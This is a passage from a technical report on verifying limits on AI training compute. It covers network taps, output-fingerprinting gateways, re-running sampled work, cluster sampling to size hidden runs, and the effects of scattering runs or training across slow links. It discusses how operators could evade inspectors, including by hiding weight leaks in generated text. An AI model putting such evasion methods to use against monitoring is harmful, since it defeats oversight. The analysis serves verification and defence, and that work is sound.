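For scale, Cankaya cites an estimate of $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1, which has 200,000 chips. At the same price per chip, the hypothetical facility would cost $4.7 billion. Taps between its pods would cost about $9 million, and taps at the most expensive optical level about $70 million.

Recording all the traffic between pods isn't feasible, because the outside links of even one pod of 256 H100s, Cankaya's example, can carry 205 terabits per second. The verifier also can't tap only a few randomly chosen links, because the operator would learn which ones they were and route around them. Cankaya therefore puts a splitter on every link and randomly chooses when to record each one. An optical switch connects one of the 256 fibres at a time to a processor, which records about 0.01% of the pod's traffic. The switch, the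 processor and the other parts cost about $25,000 for a pod worth $12 million.

A 0.01% sample of the pod's traffic over a month equals more than four minutes of everything the pod sends at full speed. A training run usually exchanges corrections at every step, so a sample of that size is almost certain to include some. The verifier can then ask the operator which declared job produced the sampled data and have that part of the job rerun. If the data came from a hidden run, no declared job would reproduce it.

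Changing w has opposite effects on the sensitivity of rack meters and of taps between pods. The hypothetical run needs at least 18 pods of 576 chips, so its copies have to communicate over tapped links. Spreading the run over more pods weakens the pulse at each rack meter but puts more traffic on the taps, unless the operator uses a training method in which the copies rarely communicate. A run that fits inside one pod sends no traffic over the tapped links.

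Google's hardware is the clearest case of such a gap. A TPU pod can hold more than 9,000 chips, and Cankaya points out that an entire frontier training run could take place inside one without its traffic crossing a tap. The hypothetical run is slightly too large for an Ironwood pod, but it would fit with 9% fewer chips. Tapping links inside the pod is also difficult, because Google sends light in both directions through the same fibre and its optical switches already use up much of the light that a splitter would need.

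Nvidia's racks use copper cables, which carry electrical signals that a splitter can't divide, so a tap has to turn the signal into digital data and send it on. Either the maker of the rack's switches could add a monitoring output to its chips, or someone could insert signal repeaters into the cables, which would delay every message by 60 nanoseconds or more. Cankaya expects both options to be costly and to need at least a year before manufacturing could start.

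Even the optical taps are unproven at this scale. Many links inside pods use a cheaper kind of fibre that leaves too little light for a splitter, so the equipment at both ends would have to be replaced, which accounts for much of the higher cost there. Links between pods have more light to spare, but measurements from Meta show that some links in a large data centre already run on weak signals, and a splitter would cause more of them to fail. Supply is also limited, as Cankaya calculates that tapping the world's AI chips at one level would take about 390,000 optical switches, while manufacturers made around 10,000 in 2023.

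### Fingerprinting what enters and leaves

A run's location in the building doesn't matter for monitoring traffic between the facility and the outside world, because that traffic always passes through the same few links. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway designed for those links. The gateway doesn't monitor traffic between chips.

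The gateway handles each packet of data in three steps:

1. It overwrites the parts of the packet's address label that the sender can choose freely, since an operator could hide messages there. The new values come from random numbers that both sides help to generate.
2. It holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, so that the timing can't carry a message either.
3. It computes a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the verifier. The operator keeps the contents and must produce them on request.

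The operator and the verifier don't have to trust each other's processors. Optical splitters give the operator a copy of everything that goes to the verifier, so the operator can repeat the calculation and confirm that only correct hashes leave the building.

Cankaya and colleagues have tested the gateway only in a Python simulation, at about 39 megabits per second. They estimate that a facility with 100,000 chips sends out at most 40 gigabytes per second, roughly 8,000 times the simulated rate. Separate products already split, clean and hash traffic at the required speeds, so the open question is whether the combination would withstand a determined attack.

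The gateway also can't detect a hidden run directly. It is meant to stop the operator from taking the results out of the building, but the operator could still encode a message in the text a language model produces, because that text depends partly on tiny rounding differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate a leak of 0.1 bits per token. In a facility with 200,000 chips that did nothing but generate text, that would be 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making the model's calculations exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage.

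### Re-running sampled work

Hashes are useful only if someone later checks what they stand for. In the MIRI system overview, Cankaya proposes checking them by repeating randomly chosen pieces of work. Shavit's scheme also repeats parts of a run, but it starts from a chip an inspector has selected. Cankaya's starts from a record of network traffic, so nobody has to open a rack to draw the sample.

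The verifier picks some of the stored hashes, and the operator feeds the matching data into a small, sealed computing cluster inside the facility. The cluster contains at least three separate computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each confirms that the data match the hash, repeats the calculation, and checks whether the work was permitted. Only the verdict leaves the cluster, and only if all the computers agree. If the operator can't produce the data, it fails the check.

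The baseline formula applies to records as well as chips. Cankaya aims to detect much smaller violations than a run on a tenth of the chips, and calculates that 3,000 clean checks would give 95% confidence that no more than 0.1% of the records are false. Computers can do these checks automatically, so thousands of them are more realistic than thousands of chip inspections.

An honest record can also fail the check, because two computers may round the same calculation differently. The operator therefore has to log the chip type, the software versions, how it divided the model among the chips, and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya has shown with a small language model that software can reproduce the rounding exactly, but not yet efficiently. The two sides would also need to agree on how to decide whether a mismatch is a fault or an attempt to cheat.

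For text generation, the monitored perimeter can be a single pod of a few hundred chips, because users' prompts and the answers constantly cross its boundary. A training run can work for weeks and send out very little data, so the records can miss it. Cankaya therefore expects monitoring training to require either a perimeter as large as the run itself or taps on the internal links that carry corrections and saved weights.

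If inspectors monitor only the outer perimeter, their sample of records may contain nothing from a hidden run. The remaining clue is that the operator has declared less work than the hardware could do. If a tenth of the chips are training in secret, the facility will produce about a tenth less text than it could, and the operator has to declare those chips idle or invent work for them. Cankaya proposes comparing the declared work with what the chips could have done, but the research on how to do this is still unpublished. Inspectors could test a claim that chips are idle by metering their racks, and random checks could find the false records created by invented work.

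## From one detected chip to the size of the run

Compute rules allow small training runs, so finding a chip that was training proves little until the verifier knows how large its job was. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives the example of the EU AI Act, which requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. The number of chips needed to reach that threshold depends on how long they run. The table assumes H100s running at full speed.

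| Length of the run | Chips needed for 10²⁵ FLOPs | Racks of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3,858 | 54 |
| 90 days | 1,286 | 18 |
| 18 months | 211 | 3 |

At this speed, the hypothetical run of 10,080 chips would pass the threshold in 12 days. A job that filled a single rack would need more than four years.

### When one chip is enough

In Shavit's scheme, one chip is enough to establish the size of a run if its weight snapshot matches a genuine transcript, because the transcript covers the whole run. Shavit calls the chip's slice of weights useless without the transcript, since the verifier doesn't know what the other slices contain or how many there are. The operator therefore has to keep a transcript of every run on the sampled chips, however small, or the verifier can't tell the small runs from the large ones.

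An operator might also present one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. To prevent this, Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random weights that the verifier can regenerate from a short seed. However, lawful fine-tuning starts from an existing model, so a verifier who allowed it would have to add the compute of the earlier runs to that of the new one.

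*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this trick to splitting a bank transfer to stay under a reporting limit. Seferis and Fist think regulators could detect the trick if cloud providers recorded the hardware and duration of each job, identified their customers and shared reports on large jobs. An operator that trains on its own chips has no independent provider to keep such records.

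Pulses in power readings don't show the size of a run either, because permitted training produces them too. Kimpson and colleagues note that measuring a run's size would require adding up the energy it used, and even that total only weakly limits the possible compute if the operator is trying to deceive the verifier.

### What two hits reveal about size

Suppose the verifier reads one chip in each of 22 racks and two of the chips were training. The obvious estimate of the run share is 2 ÷ 22, or 9%, but the uncertainty is very large. The lower end of the exact 95% interval is the share at which two or more hits would have only a 2.5% chance:

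1 − (1 − q)²² − 22q(1 − q)²¹ = 0.025, which gives q = 1.1%

The upper end is the share at which two or fewer hits would have only a 2.5% chance:

(1 − q)²² + 22q(1 − q)²¹ + 231q²(1 − q)²⁰ = 0.025, which gives q = 29.2%

The run could therefore have anywhere from about 1,100 to 29,400 chips. Over 90 days, the lower number is too few to reach 10²⁵ FLOPs, and the higher is more than 20 times the number needed. Narrowing the estimate to 10% plus or minus two percentage points would take about 860 single-chip readings. All of this assumes that both chips worked on the same run, which the sample alone can't show.

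### Tracing the run from the first hit

It takes fewer readings to start from a hit and examine what surrounds it. Thompson (1989) developed this method in *Adaptive Cluster Sampling* for things that are rare but occur in groups. In a survey of an endangered bird, for example, observers find none at most sites, but where they find one, the neighbouring sites often have more.

The method has four steps:

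1. Draw a random sample of units.
2. If a unit meets a chosen condition, examine its neighbours.
3. If a neighbour also meets the condition, examine its neighbours too.
4. Stop when every unit around the edge of the group fails the condition.

In Thompson's illustration, a first sample of 10 squares on a map of 400 grows to 45.

No published work appears to apply adaptive cluster sampling to AI chips, so the figures for racks are new calculations. The units are racks, and the inspector reads one chip in each. A rack meets the condition if its chip belongs to the same job as the first hit, and its neighbours are the racks before and after it in network order. If the run fills 140 consecutive racks and the first sample of 22 racks hit two of them, the inspector then reads the other 138 and one rack outside the run at each end, for a total of 162 racks.

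Adaptive cluster sampling can be slow, and PNNL's *Adaptive Cluster Sampling for Estimating a Mean* recommends it mainly where results come back quickly. Checking one rack at a time in each direction from a hit in the middle of the run requires about 70 rounds, which could take months if the operator ships every tray to a neutral site.

The inspector can speed this up by jumping 1, 2, 4, 8 and more racks away until reaching a clean one, then repeatedly halving the gap. This finds both ends of the run with at most 28 readings, although a spare rack in the middle could be mistaken for an end of the run. The inspector can also stop early, because 18 racks are enough to perform 10²⁵ FLOPs in 90 days.

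The choice of neighbours matters more than the speed. If the scheduler gave the run whichever 18 pods were free, a search through adjacent racks would usually end at the edge of the first pod, having found only eight racks with 576 chips, or 6% of the run. To find the rest, the inspector has to follow the data from one pod to the next.

More than 99% of chip pairs in a run have no direct traffic, according to a finding cited in *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). But chips communicate within groups, and these groups overlap, which connects the whole run. Suppose the hypothetical run's 10,080 chips are divided into tensor-parallel groups of 8, pipelines of 10 and data-parallel groups of 126 (8 × 10 × 126 = 10,080). Every chip belongs to one group of each kind, so an inspector who could list the members of each group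 could trace a path from any chip to any other in at most three steps.

Engineers already trace jobs this way. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Huawei's cloud business uses to find out why customers' training jobs are slow. Customers don't reveal which machines each job uses, so the system takes one minute of records from the network switches and puts any two chips that exchanged data into the same job. Traffic inside a server never reaches a switch, so the system also uses a list of which chips share a server. On a cluster of 2,880 chips, it found 19 jobs, and the engineers confirmed the result with the jobs' owners.

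The method needs no help from whoever runs the job, but it does need switch records that haven't been falsified, and in an inspection the operator would supply them. Network taps could give the verifier an independent copy. One minute of records would miss any link between copies of the model that communicate less than once a minute.

### Correcting for the follow-up

Once the inspector has traced a run to its edges, its size can be found by counting. If the verifier also wants to estimate how much training the whole building is doing, including jobs that the first sample missed, an ordinary average must be corrected. It would be far too high because the inspector deliberately examined racks next to a hit during the follow-up. In the example, 140 of the 162 racks examined, or 86%, belong to the run, while the true share is 10%.

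Thompson's solution is to weight each traced job by its chance of discovery. In the version that PNNL uses, with N racks in the building, n racks in the first sample and x racks in a traced job, the estimated share is

(1 ÷ N) × Σ (x ÷ α), where α = 1 − C(N − x, n) ÷ C(N, n)

The sum runs over the jobs found, and α is the probability that the first sample hits a job of that size. For the hypothetical run, α is 0.903 and the estimate is 140 ÷ (1,400 × 0.903), or 11.1%. The 9.7% of possible samples that miss the run give an estimate of zero, so the average over all possible samples is exactly 10%. The estimate excludes clean racks that the inspector examined only during the follow-up.

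Small jobs get a large weight. A job that fills one rack has only a 1.6% chance of discovery, so if the first sample had also hit one, that job would count as 64 racks and raise the estimate to 15.6%.

Tracing is a poor way to estimate the total. In Thompson's example with yes-or-no data, the weighted estimate was no more precise than one from an ordinary random sample of the same expected size until the first sample reached 50 of the 400 squares. With a first sample of ten squares, its variance was 72% higher than that of the estimate from the random sample.

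If the verifier drew the first sample block by block, the formula for α changes. *Stratified adaptive cluster sampling* (Thompson, 1991) explains that a search can cross from one block into another, which complicates the estimate. The verifier has to calculate α from all the blocks the job touches. With 20 blocks, a run in 140 consecutive racks always fills one of them, so α is 1 and the estimate is exactly 10%.

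### What a training process records about its peers

A chip may hold a list of the other chips in its job. Training software on Nvidia hardware usually moves data between chips with a library called NCCL. Nvidia's *Creating a Communicator* explains that chips exchange data within groups called communicators, in which each chip has its own number. A program can look up how many chips are in a communicator or split it into smaller ones.

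NCCL also includes a monitoring service, described in NVIDIA's *RAS*, that starts with every job by default and connects all the job's processes. An inspector who queried any one process would get the total number of servers and chips in the job and a summary of its communicators. A more detailed format gives the network address of each chip's server.

In NVIDIA's example, a job has 32 chips on four servers, divided into eight communicators of four chips each. An inspector who looked at only one communicator would think the job had four chips. AMD documents the same report for its own chips.

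The service answers only while the job is running, so the inspector has to query it before pulling out a tray. If some processes stop responding, the others list them as missing, along with their server addresses. An operator who shut down part of a run just before an inspection could therefore leave evidence of that part in the processes still running.

A separate tool, NCCL Inspector, can leave records that outlast the job. It regularly writes the size of each communicator and the name of the server to disk, according to NVIDIA's *Enhancing Communication Observability of AI Workloads with NCCL Inspector*.

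However, the operator controls all of these records. NVIDIA provides a setting that turns the monitoring service off, and NCCL Inspector works only if the user turns it on. The operator could also modify the library to report fewer chips. Text-generation workers in a reinforcement learning run might not appear if they receive their weights by another route.

The records still help the inspector decide where to look. The inspector can confirm the listed racks by checking a few at random, and test for missing ones by sampling the rest of the building. If the records listed only 70 of the run's 140 racks, the other 70 would be among 1,330 unlisted racks, and an inspector who checked 43 of those at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one.

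### Scattered runs take longer to trace

With one random chip per rack, the chance of a first hit stays at 10% per draw, no matter how scattered the run is. But if the run has only seven or eight chips in every rack, the search from rack to rack usually fails at the first step, because sampling one random chip from each of the two neighbouring racks misses the run 81% of the time.

The inspector then has to read more chips per rack. A 90% chance of recognising a rack that holds seven of the run's chips takes 20 readings. Doing that in all 1,400 racks takes 28,000 readings, compared with 141 to trace a contiguous run from a single hit. Finding just the 1,286 chips needed to perform 10²⁵ FLOPs in 90 days means collecting evidence from about 179 racks, compared with 18 for a contiguous run.

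The size of an evenly spread run is easier to estimate, though. If the inspector reads all 72 chips in one rack and finds that seven or eight belong to the same job, this suggests a run share of about 10%. The operator could defeat the estimate by spreading the run unevenly, so the inspector would have to check several racks chosen at random. Peer and switch records help most with scattered runs because they link the run's chips to one another wherever they are.

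### Small lawful jobs in the same pod

A search that checks only whether the next chip was training can make many lawful jobs look like one violation. If the 19 jobs that Jiang and colleagues found filled the cluster's 2,880 chips, they averaged about 150 chips each. At full speed, an average job would need more than two years to reach 10²⁵ FLOPs, but a single run on all 2,880 chips would need only 40 days.

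The inspector therefore has to establish that two chips worked on the same job, which requires a transcript, traffic records or peer records. Hashes of the weights aren't enough on their own, because two chips in one run usually hold different slices of the model and save them at different times, so their hashes differ just as the hashes of two unrelated runs do.

Lawful jobs also produce hits that need follow-up. Suppose 40% of the chips in the building are doing permitted training in jobs of two racks each. A first sample of 22 racks would hit about nine of these jobs and about two racks of the large run. Clearing each small job takes about three more readings, one in its other rack and one in the rack on each side, or about 27 for all nine.

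An operator could exploit this by registering one large run as many small jobs, each with its own peer list. Seferis and Fist describe a version in which separate cloud accounts each train a copy of the model and periodically share their updates. Each peer list would cover only its own job, so the inspector would also have to check what data passes between jobs, such as model weights, which unrelated jobs have little reason to send each other.

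## What scattering a run costs and whether it hides it

A scattered run takes longer to trace, but the verifier has to find it first. The operator chooses the placement before the verifier draws the sample, and may know which sampling design to expect. The table compares three placements of the hypothetical run under four sampling designs, each with 20 draws. The run fills either 140 neighbouring racks, 140 racks spread evenly over the facility (seven in each of 20 blocks), or a tenth of each of the 1,400 racks.

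| How the verifier uses 20 draws | Contiguous | Whole racks, spread evenly | A tenth of every rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 20 random chips | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Reads every chip in 20 random racks | 88% | 88% | 100% |
| Reads one random chip in each of 20 network blocks | 100% | 88% | 88% |
| Meters 20 random racks, and the meter needs half the rack to be training | 88% | 88% | 0% |

These are new calculations. They assume that every chip in the run carries evidence and that the verifier's map of the network is correct.

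With random chips, placement has no effect, and 20 draws all miss with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%.

A sample of 20 whole racks contains 1,440 chips, of which 144 belong to the run on average, however the run is placed. Scattering the run changes only how those chips are distributed among the racks. When the run fills its racks, an average of two of the 20 sampled racks belong to it, but an unlucky sample contains none. When the run takes a tenth of every rack, each sampled rack holds seven or eight of its chips, so the verifier is certain to sample some of them.

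The block design always finds a contiguous run, because such a run fills at least one block. Spreading the run evenly lowers the chance of detection back to 88%, the minimum for any placement.

The meter does as well as sampling a random chip when the run fills its racks, but seven or eight training chips in a rack are too few to reach the assumed threshold of one half.

Scattering therefore weakens two of the four designs. It makes the block design no better than sampling random chips, and it can defeat the meters completely. It has no effect on sampling random chips, and it makes reading whole racks more effective. Reading one random chip in each metered rack still covers what the meters miss.

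Spreading whole racks evenly is the operator's safest choice in the table, because it holds detection to 88% under every design. But the verifier can guarantee at least 88% by using any of the first three designs. Compared with a contiguous run, the most the operator can do is raise the number of draws the verifier needs from 14 to 22 for 90% detection, or from 18 to 44 for 99%.

### The cost of crossing between pods

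The best published measurements of how distance affects a large training run come from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Its engineers worked with researchers at the University of Cambridge and elsewhere to build Arnold, a scheduler that places large runs according to the traffic between their chips. The tests by He and colleagues used a cluster of more than 2,000 servers with eight Nvidia H800 chips each. One layer of switches joins the servers in a rack, a second joins racks into pods (which they call minipods), and a third joins the pods. In the parts of the cluster they describe, a pod has about 90 servers, or a little over 700 chips.

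Moving a run's servers around within one pod changed the training speed of a 24-billion-parameter model by at most 0.3% and had a negligible effect on other models. The slowest link in a group of chips usually limits the speed of the whole group, and in a large run that link tends to be between pods.

Crossing between pods reduced bandwidth much more. He et al. ran standard communication tests on groups of chips spread over more and more pods. Bandwidth fell by up to 17% for collective operations, in which all the chips in a group exchange data, and by up to 70% for point-to-point transfers from one chip to another. Data parallelism relies on collective operations, while pipelines use point-to-point transfers.

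A 70% loss of bandwidth slows training by less than 70%, because pipeline messages are small and chips spend much of their time calculating. In one example of a model with 7 billion parameters, pipeline messages are about 30 megabytes, compared with 2 gigabytes for data parallelism. In ByteDance's production runs, communication took 30% to 50% of the time.

To measure the effect on training itself, the team ran scaled-down versions of production models on 96 chips in two pods, using three placements. The best one kept each pipeline inside a pod. It improved speed by 2.3% on average for a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, and by 1.8% for a mixture-of-experts model. On a separate cluster with less powerful L20 chips, the best placements improved speed by 1.4% for one dense model and 0.5% for another. The gain grew when the team added layers to a model.

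He and colleagues then used Arnold for real training. They compared it with MegaScale, a system designed for runs of around 10,000 chips.

| Size of the run | Cut in the largest number of pods per data-parallel group | Cut in the largest number of pods per pipeline | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 208 chips | 3-fold | 2-fold | 5.7% |
| More than 9,600 chips | 1.5-fold | 1.3-fold | 10.6% |

The larger run took up more than half of the cluster, so the scheduler had fewer placements to choose from. A smaller improvement in placement still produced a larger gain in speed. Distance between pods probably slows training more as runs grow, and the hypothetical run of 10,080 chips is about the size of ByteDance's.

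The 10.6% compares two schedulers that were both designed to make the run fast, so it doesn't measure what an operator would lose by scattering a run on purpose. No published study appears to have measured that. The loss could be larger than 10.6%, since the run's racks in MegaScale were not kept apart on purpose. It could also be smaller, because it depends on which traffic crosses between pods rather than on how many racks are in different pods. Training methods that need little bandwidth would reduce the loss further.

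### When other jobs share the network

A scattered run depends more on links shared with other jobs. Before opening their cluster to users, He and colleagues tested the effect of this sharing with three jobs that each occupied thousands of chips in several pods and exchanged data constantly. Interference reduced bandwidth by at most 5%.

Losses on public supercomputers were sometimes much larger. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 450 experiments on systems that included JUPITER in Germany and Leonardo in Italy. Both machines divide their chips into groups of roughly 700 to 960, similar in size to ByteDance's pods. When a job had its part of the machine to itself, its placement made little or no difference to how well it scaled.

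That changed when several jobs ran at once. On JUPITER, jobs of 224 chips spread over several groups slowed by about 15% on average. Similar jobs slowed by only 5% when the scheduler placed their servers in blocks of four under the same switch. On Leonardo, jobs of about 1,000 chips with expert parallelism slowed by as much as 65% on average. The machine's ordinary scheduler had spread them over more than ten groups, and they spent almost half their time communicating. Leonardo jobs in three groups or fewer showed no such slowdown.

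The result depends heavily on the network. On LUMI, a Finnish supercomputer with eight chips per server, jobs that combined pipelines with other forms of parallelism showed no significant slowdown. The benchmark also probably overstates how much congestion slows real runs, because it sends real messages but replaces the calculations with timed pauses. In one check, an actual training program took about 2.5 times as long as the benchmark because it does a lot of work that the pauses leave out. Real runs therefore probably spend a smaller share of their time on communication.

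A run that fills whole racks but spreads them over many pods slows by anywhere from a few percent to more than half, depending on the network and its other users. On a large, well-built network with little competing traffic, the slowdown may be too small to deter an operator from scattering a run, so a verifier can't assume the run is contiguous.

### Splitting a scale-up domain

A run that takes a tenth of every rack has to give up most of the fast links inside the racks, which reduces bandwidth much more than spreading across pods does. *Zero-SM NCCL* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured transfers between two Nvidia B200 chips. The chips exchanged data at 658 to 773 GB/s inside one server, depending on the software, and at 50 GB/s between two servers, a drop of more than 92%.

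The gap is similar for a 72-chip rack, where the rated speeds are 900 GB/s in each direction inside the rack and 100 GB/s through the network card to anything outside (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink*).

Chips that sit together can partly make up for slow outside links, because each brings its own network card. In a common operation called AllGather, every chip in a group ends up with the data of all the others. If the group's chips are in the same servers, each piece of data has to enter a server only once, and the fast links inside then pass it on. The measurements in *Zero-SM NCCL* come with an upper limit for eight-chip servers, which can be rewritten for any number of chips per server:

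50g × N ÷ (N − 1) × (n − 1) ÷ n

Here g is the number of chips the group has in each server, N is the number of servers, and n is the total number of chips in the group. The result is a bandwidth in GB/s, adjusted so that groups of different sizes can be compared. For 64 chips in eight full servers, the limit is 450 GB/s, and the measured value was 436 GB/s. The limit would fall to 210 GB/s if the same chips were spread over 16 servers with four in each, and to 50 GB/s with one chip in each of 64 servers. Inside a single scale-up domain, AllGather reached 714 to 746 GB/s.

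As was the case between pods, a whole training run slows by less than the bandwidth falls. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on one of Nvidia's language models, describes an accidental case of scattering. The reinforcement learning software didn't account for which chips shared a rack, so groups of chips that exchanged data for expert parallelism could end up spread over several racks. Throughput rose by 20% when the engineers changed the software to keep each group inside one rack. This is the closest published case to a run with badly split domains.

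A run with about eight chips in each rack would resemble one on older eight-chip servers. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) compares scale-up domains of different sizes for a model with 480 billion parameters. On 32,000 chips, per-chip utilisation was 87% with domains of 32 chips and 68% with domains of eight, so the run on eight-chip domains would need about 28% more computing time for the same work. On 8,000 chips, larger domains brought no significant improvement, because communication wasn't yet slowing the run.

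The hypothetical run has 10,080 chips, much closer to the smaller case. Developers also still train new models on hardware that has fast links only within small groups of chips. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes mixture-of-experts training on servers with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, where any group larger than eight has to use the slower network. Splitting racks therefore wastes expensive links and can slow a run considerably, but it doesn't make training impossible. It lowers the chance of detection only where the verifier relies on meters alone.

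### What the rest of the facility loses

Scattering also imposes a cost on other jobs, because it breaks up the space that large ones need. Zhou and Wu put this as a simple condition. Suppose a cluster has N nodes. The current jobs touch N₁ of them when scattered, but would touch only N₂ if packed. A new job that needs w completely empty nodes can't start if

N − N₁ < w ≤ N − N₂

even when the cluster has enough free chips in total.

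The same condition applies to pods. The hypothetical facility has 175 pods of eight racks each. A tightly packed run uses racks in 18 pods and leaves 157 empty. If the run takes one rack in each of 140 pods, only 35 stay empty. A lawful job that needs 50 whole pods could start in the first case but not in the second, although the number of free chips is the same.

If the run takes a tenth of the chips in every rack, no rack is empty, so a job that needs all 72 chips in a rack can't start. Each rack still has 64 or 65 free chips, so a job built from groups of 64 might fit. The loss depends on what the facility's other users need.

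Zhou and Wu replayed 90 minutes from a record of real cluster use to show how serious such gaps can become. Most of the schedulers they tested left 60 to 80 nodes partly used when better packing would have emptied or filled them. Only 20 to 30 nodes were empty, while over 90% of the waiting jobs needed more than 30. Between 10% and 20% of the chips stayed idle throughout, even though there were always enough free chips for the next job. Their own scheduler, which moves running jobs to close the gaps, never left more than two nodes partly used in this way and kept total waiting to about ten minutes.

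The same idle share in the hypothetical facility would be 10,000 to 20,000 chips, or one to two times the number the hidden run uses. This is only a rough guide to scale, because the gaps in the replay came from many small jobs rather than one scattered run. Ordinary gaps close when jobs finish, but those around a hidden run could last for months. An operator who rents out the facility would lose income from the idle chips, while one with no other large jobs would lose very little.

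Packing also leaves servers idle, because the scheduler has to clear a space before a large run starts. A simulation by He and colleagues for Arnold gave the scheduler four hours' notice of a run that needed more than 1,200 servers. The share of servers in use fell from 90% to below 50% while the scheduler held the space free. Even if all 1,200 servers had been idle for the full four hours, the lost time would be less than 0.6% of the computing time in a 30-day run. Avoiding that loss is therefore a poor reason to scatter a run that lasts for months.

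### More time or more chips

If scattering slows a run, the operator has to run it for longer or give it more chips, and either choice exposes it to more inspection. Suppose a packed run would take 90 days, and the verifier reads 22 random chips in that time and continues at that rate until the run ends.

| Extra computing time because of scattering | Length with the same chips | Chips needed to finish in 90 days | Detection in either case |
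|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 10,080 | 90% |
| 10% | 99 days | 11,088 | 92% |
| 20% | 108 days | 12,096 | 94% |
| 65% | 149 days | 16,632 | 98% |

If the verifier samples chips at random, scattering therefore makes the run slightly easier to find, and it also costs money. *Zero-SM NCCL* uses a cloud price of $10.50 an hour for one of Nvidia's GB200 chips. At that price, the hypothetical run would cost about $229 million over 90 days, and a 10% slowdown would add $23 million. A company that owns its chips would pay less, but the added cost is large for a gain that the verifier can cancel with eight more readings at the 90% level, or 26 more at the 99% level.

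The operator could also change the length of the run deliberately. Shavit examined a run that uses fewer chips for longer, to make it less likely that any one inspection finds it. If the run uses a k-th of the chips for k times as long, the chance of detecting it is

1 − (1 − q ÷ k)^(ks)

where s is the number of chips that the verifier reads during the original length of the run. Each reading is less likely to hit, but there are k times as many of them. For the hypothetical run with 22 readings every 90 days, detection falls from 90.2% to 89.0% if the operator uses a tenth of the chips for 900 days. However far the operator stretches the run, detection stays above 88.9%. Shavit calculated the effect for runs on up to 20% of the chips and stretches of up to 100 times, with sampling set for 90% detection. The loss was always less than 5%.

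This result assumes that every sampled chip from the run holds a snapshot and that the verifier keeps sampling at the same rate throughout. The stretched run would have only 1,008 chips in the facility, so a single inspection of 22 chips would have a 20% chance of finding it. Regular inspections matter more than large ones here. The verifier would also have only a 20% chance of finding the stretched run in the first 90 days, but by then the run would have done just a tenth of its work.

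Shavit also considers an operator who uses more chips, each for less time, hoping that many of them never save a snapshot. The total amount of computing stays the same, so the expected number of snapshots does too. If each chip saves f snapshots a day on average, the share of the run's chips with a snapshot after t days is 1 − e^(−ft). As t gets shorter, this share falls more slowly than the number of chips rises, so the expected number of chips with a snapshot goes up. The table applies the formula to a sample of 20 random chips and a run that would take 10,080 chips 30 days, with each chip saving a snapshot every ten days on average.

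| Chips in the run | Days on each chip | Run's chips with a snapshot | Chance of a hit per draw | Detection with 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,080 | 30 | 95% | 9.5% | 86% |
| 20,160 | 15 | 78% | 15.5% | 97% |
| 100,800 | 3 | 26% | 25.9% | 99.8% |

Shavit proves that spreading the work in this way never lowers the chance of detection, whether all the chips work at once or one group takes over from another. The proof assumes that chips save snapshots at random and independently, that the verifier draws the sample after the run has ended, and that the run fits within one monitoring period. Shavit notes that the proof extends to several periods.

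The last way to thin out a run is to divide it among several owners. Shavit warns that operators could collude, each contributing a small part of its chips, and that a government could force its companies to do so. Suppose ten facilities of 100,800 chips each contribute 1,008 to the run. Inspectors who read 22 chips at one facility find the run 20% of the time, while those who read 22 at each of the ten find it 89% of the time. Shavit proposes treating all the operators as one and sampling their combined chips. This takes many more inspections, and he expects it to be feasible only for the largest runs.

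## Training across slow links

An operator can divide a run among distant sites only if the training tolerates slow links between them. Ordinary training works poorly over slow links because the copies of the model exchange corrections at every step. Since 2023, researchers have made those exchanges much less frequent and much smaller. If their methods work for the largest models, operators will have little reason to keep a run's racks together, and verifiers won't be able to assume that they are.

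### Many local steps, then one exchange

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. It divides the chips into islands, with fast links inside each island and slow links between them. Training then goes in rounds:

1. Each island starts with an identical copy of the whole model and its own share of the training data.
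2. It trains its copy for several hundred steps without contacting the other islands.
3. It subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The difference is its update.
4. The islands exchange their updates and average them.
5. Each island applies the average to the weights from the start of the round, together with part of the changes from earlier rounds. All the copies are now identical again, and the next round begins.

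If θ stands for the shared weights at the start of a round and θᵢ for the weights of island i at the end, the average update of M islands is

Δ = (1 ÷ M) × Σ (θ − θᵢ)

In the main test, eight islands trained a model with 150 million parameters and exchanged updates every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower means better text prediction). Ordinary training with the same data and compute communicated 500 times as often and reached a slightly worse 15.30.

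The method works less well as the number of islands grows, but better as models get larger. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, compared it with ordinary training at several model sizes. With eight islands, the loss (the model's prediction error) was 3.9% higher than under ordinary training for a model of 35 million parameters and 1.1% higher for one of 2.4 billion. With two islands, models of 2.4, 4 and 10 billion parameters all did slightly better than under ordinary training.

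Loss falls slowly as training compute increases, so a loss 1.1% higher is equivalent to a much larger percentage cut in compute. Interpolating between the ordinary runs at 1.3 and 2.4 billion parameters suggests a cut of about a fifth.

### Smaller and smoother exchanges

DiLoCo still sends the whole update at once, so the links have to handle a large burst while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) has the islands exchange one part of the model at a time, keep training while the data travels, and shorten each number in the update to four bits. A billion-parameter model reached the same loss as under ordinary training, while the islands exchanged 11 terabytes instead of 4,418.

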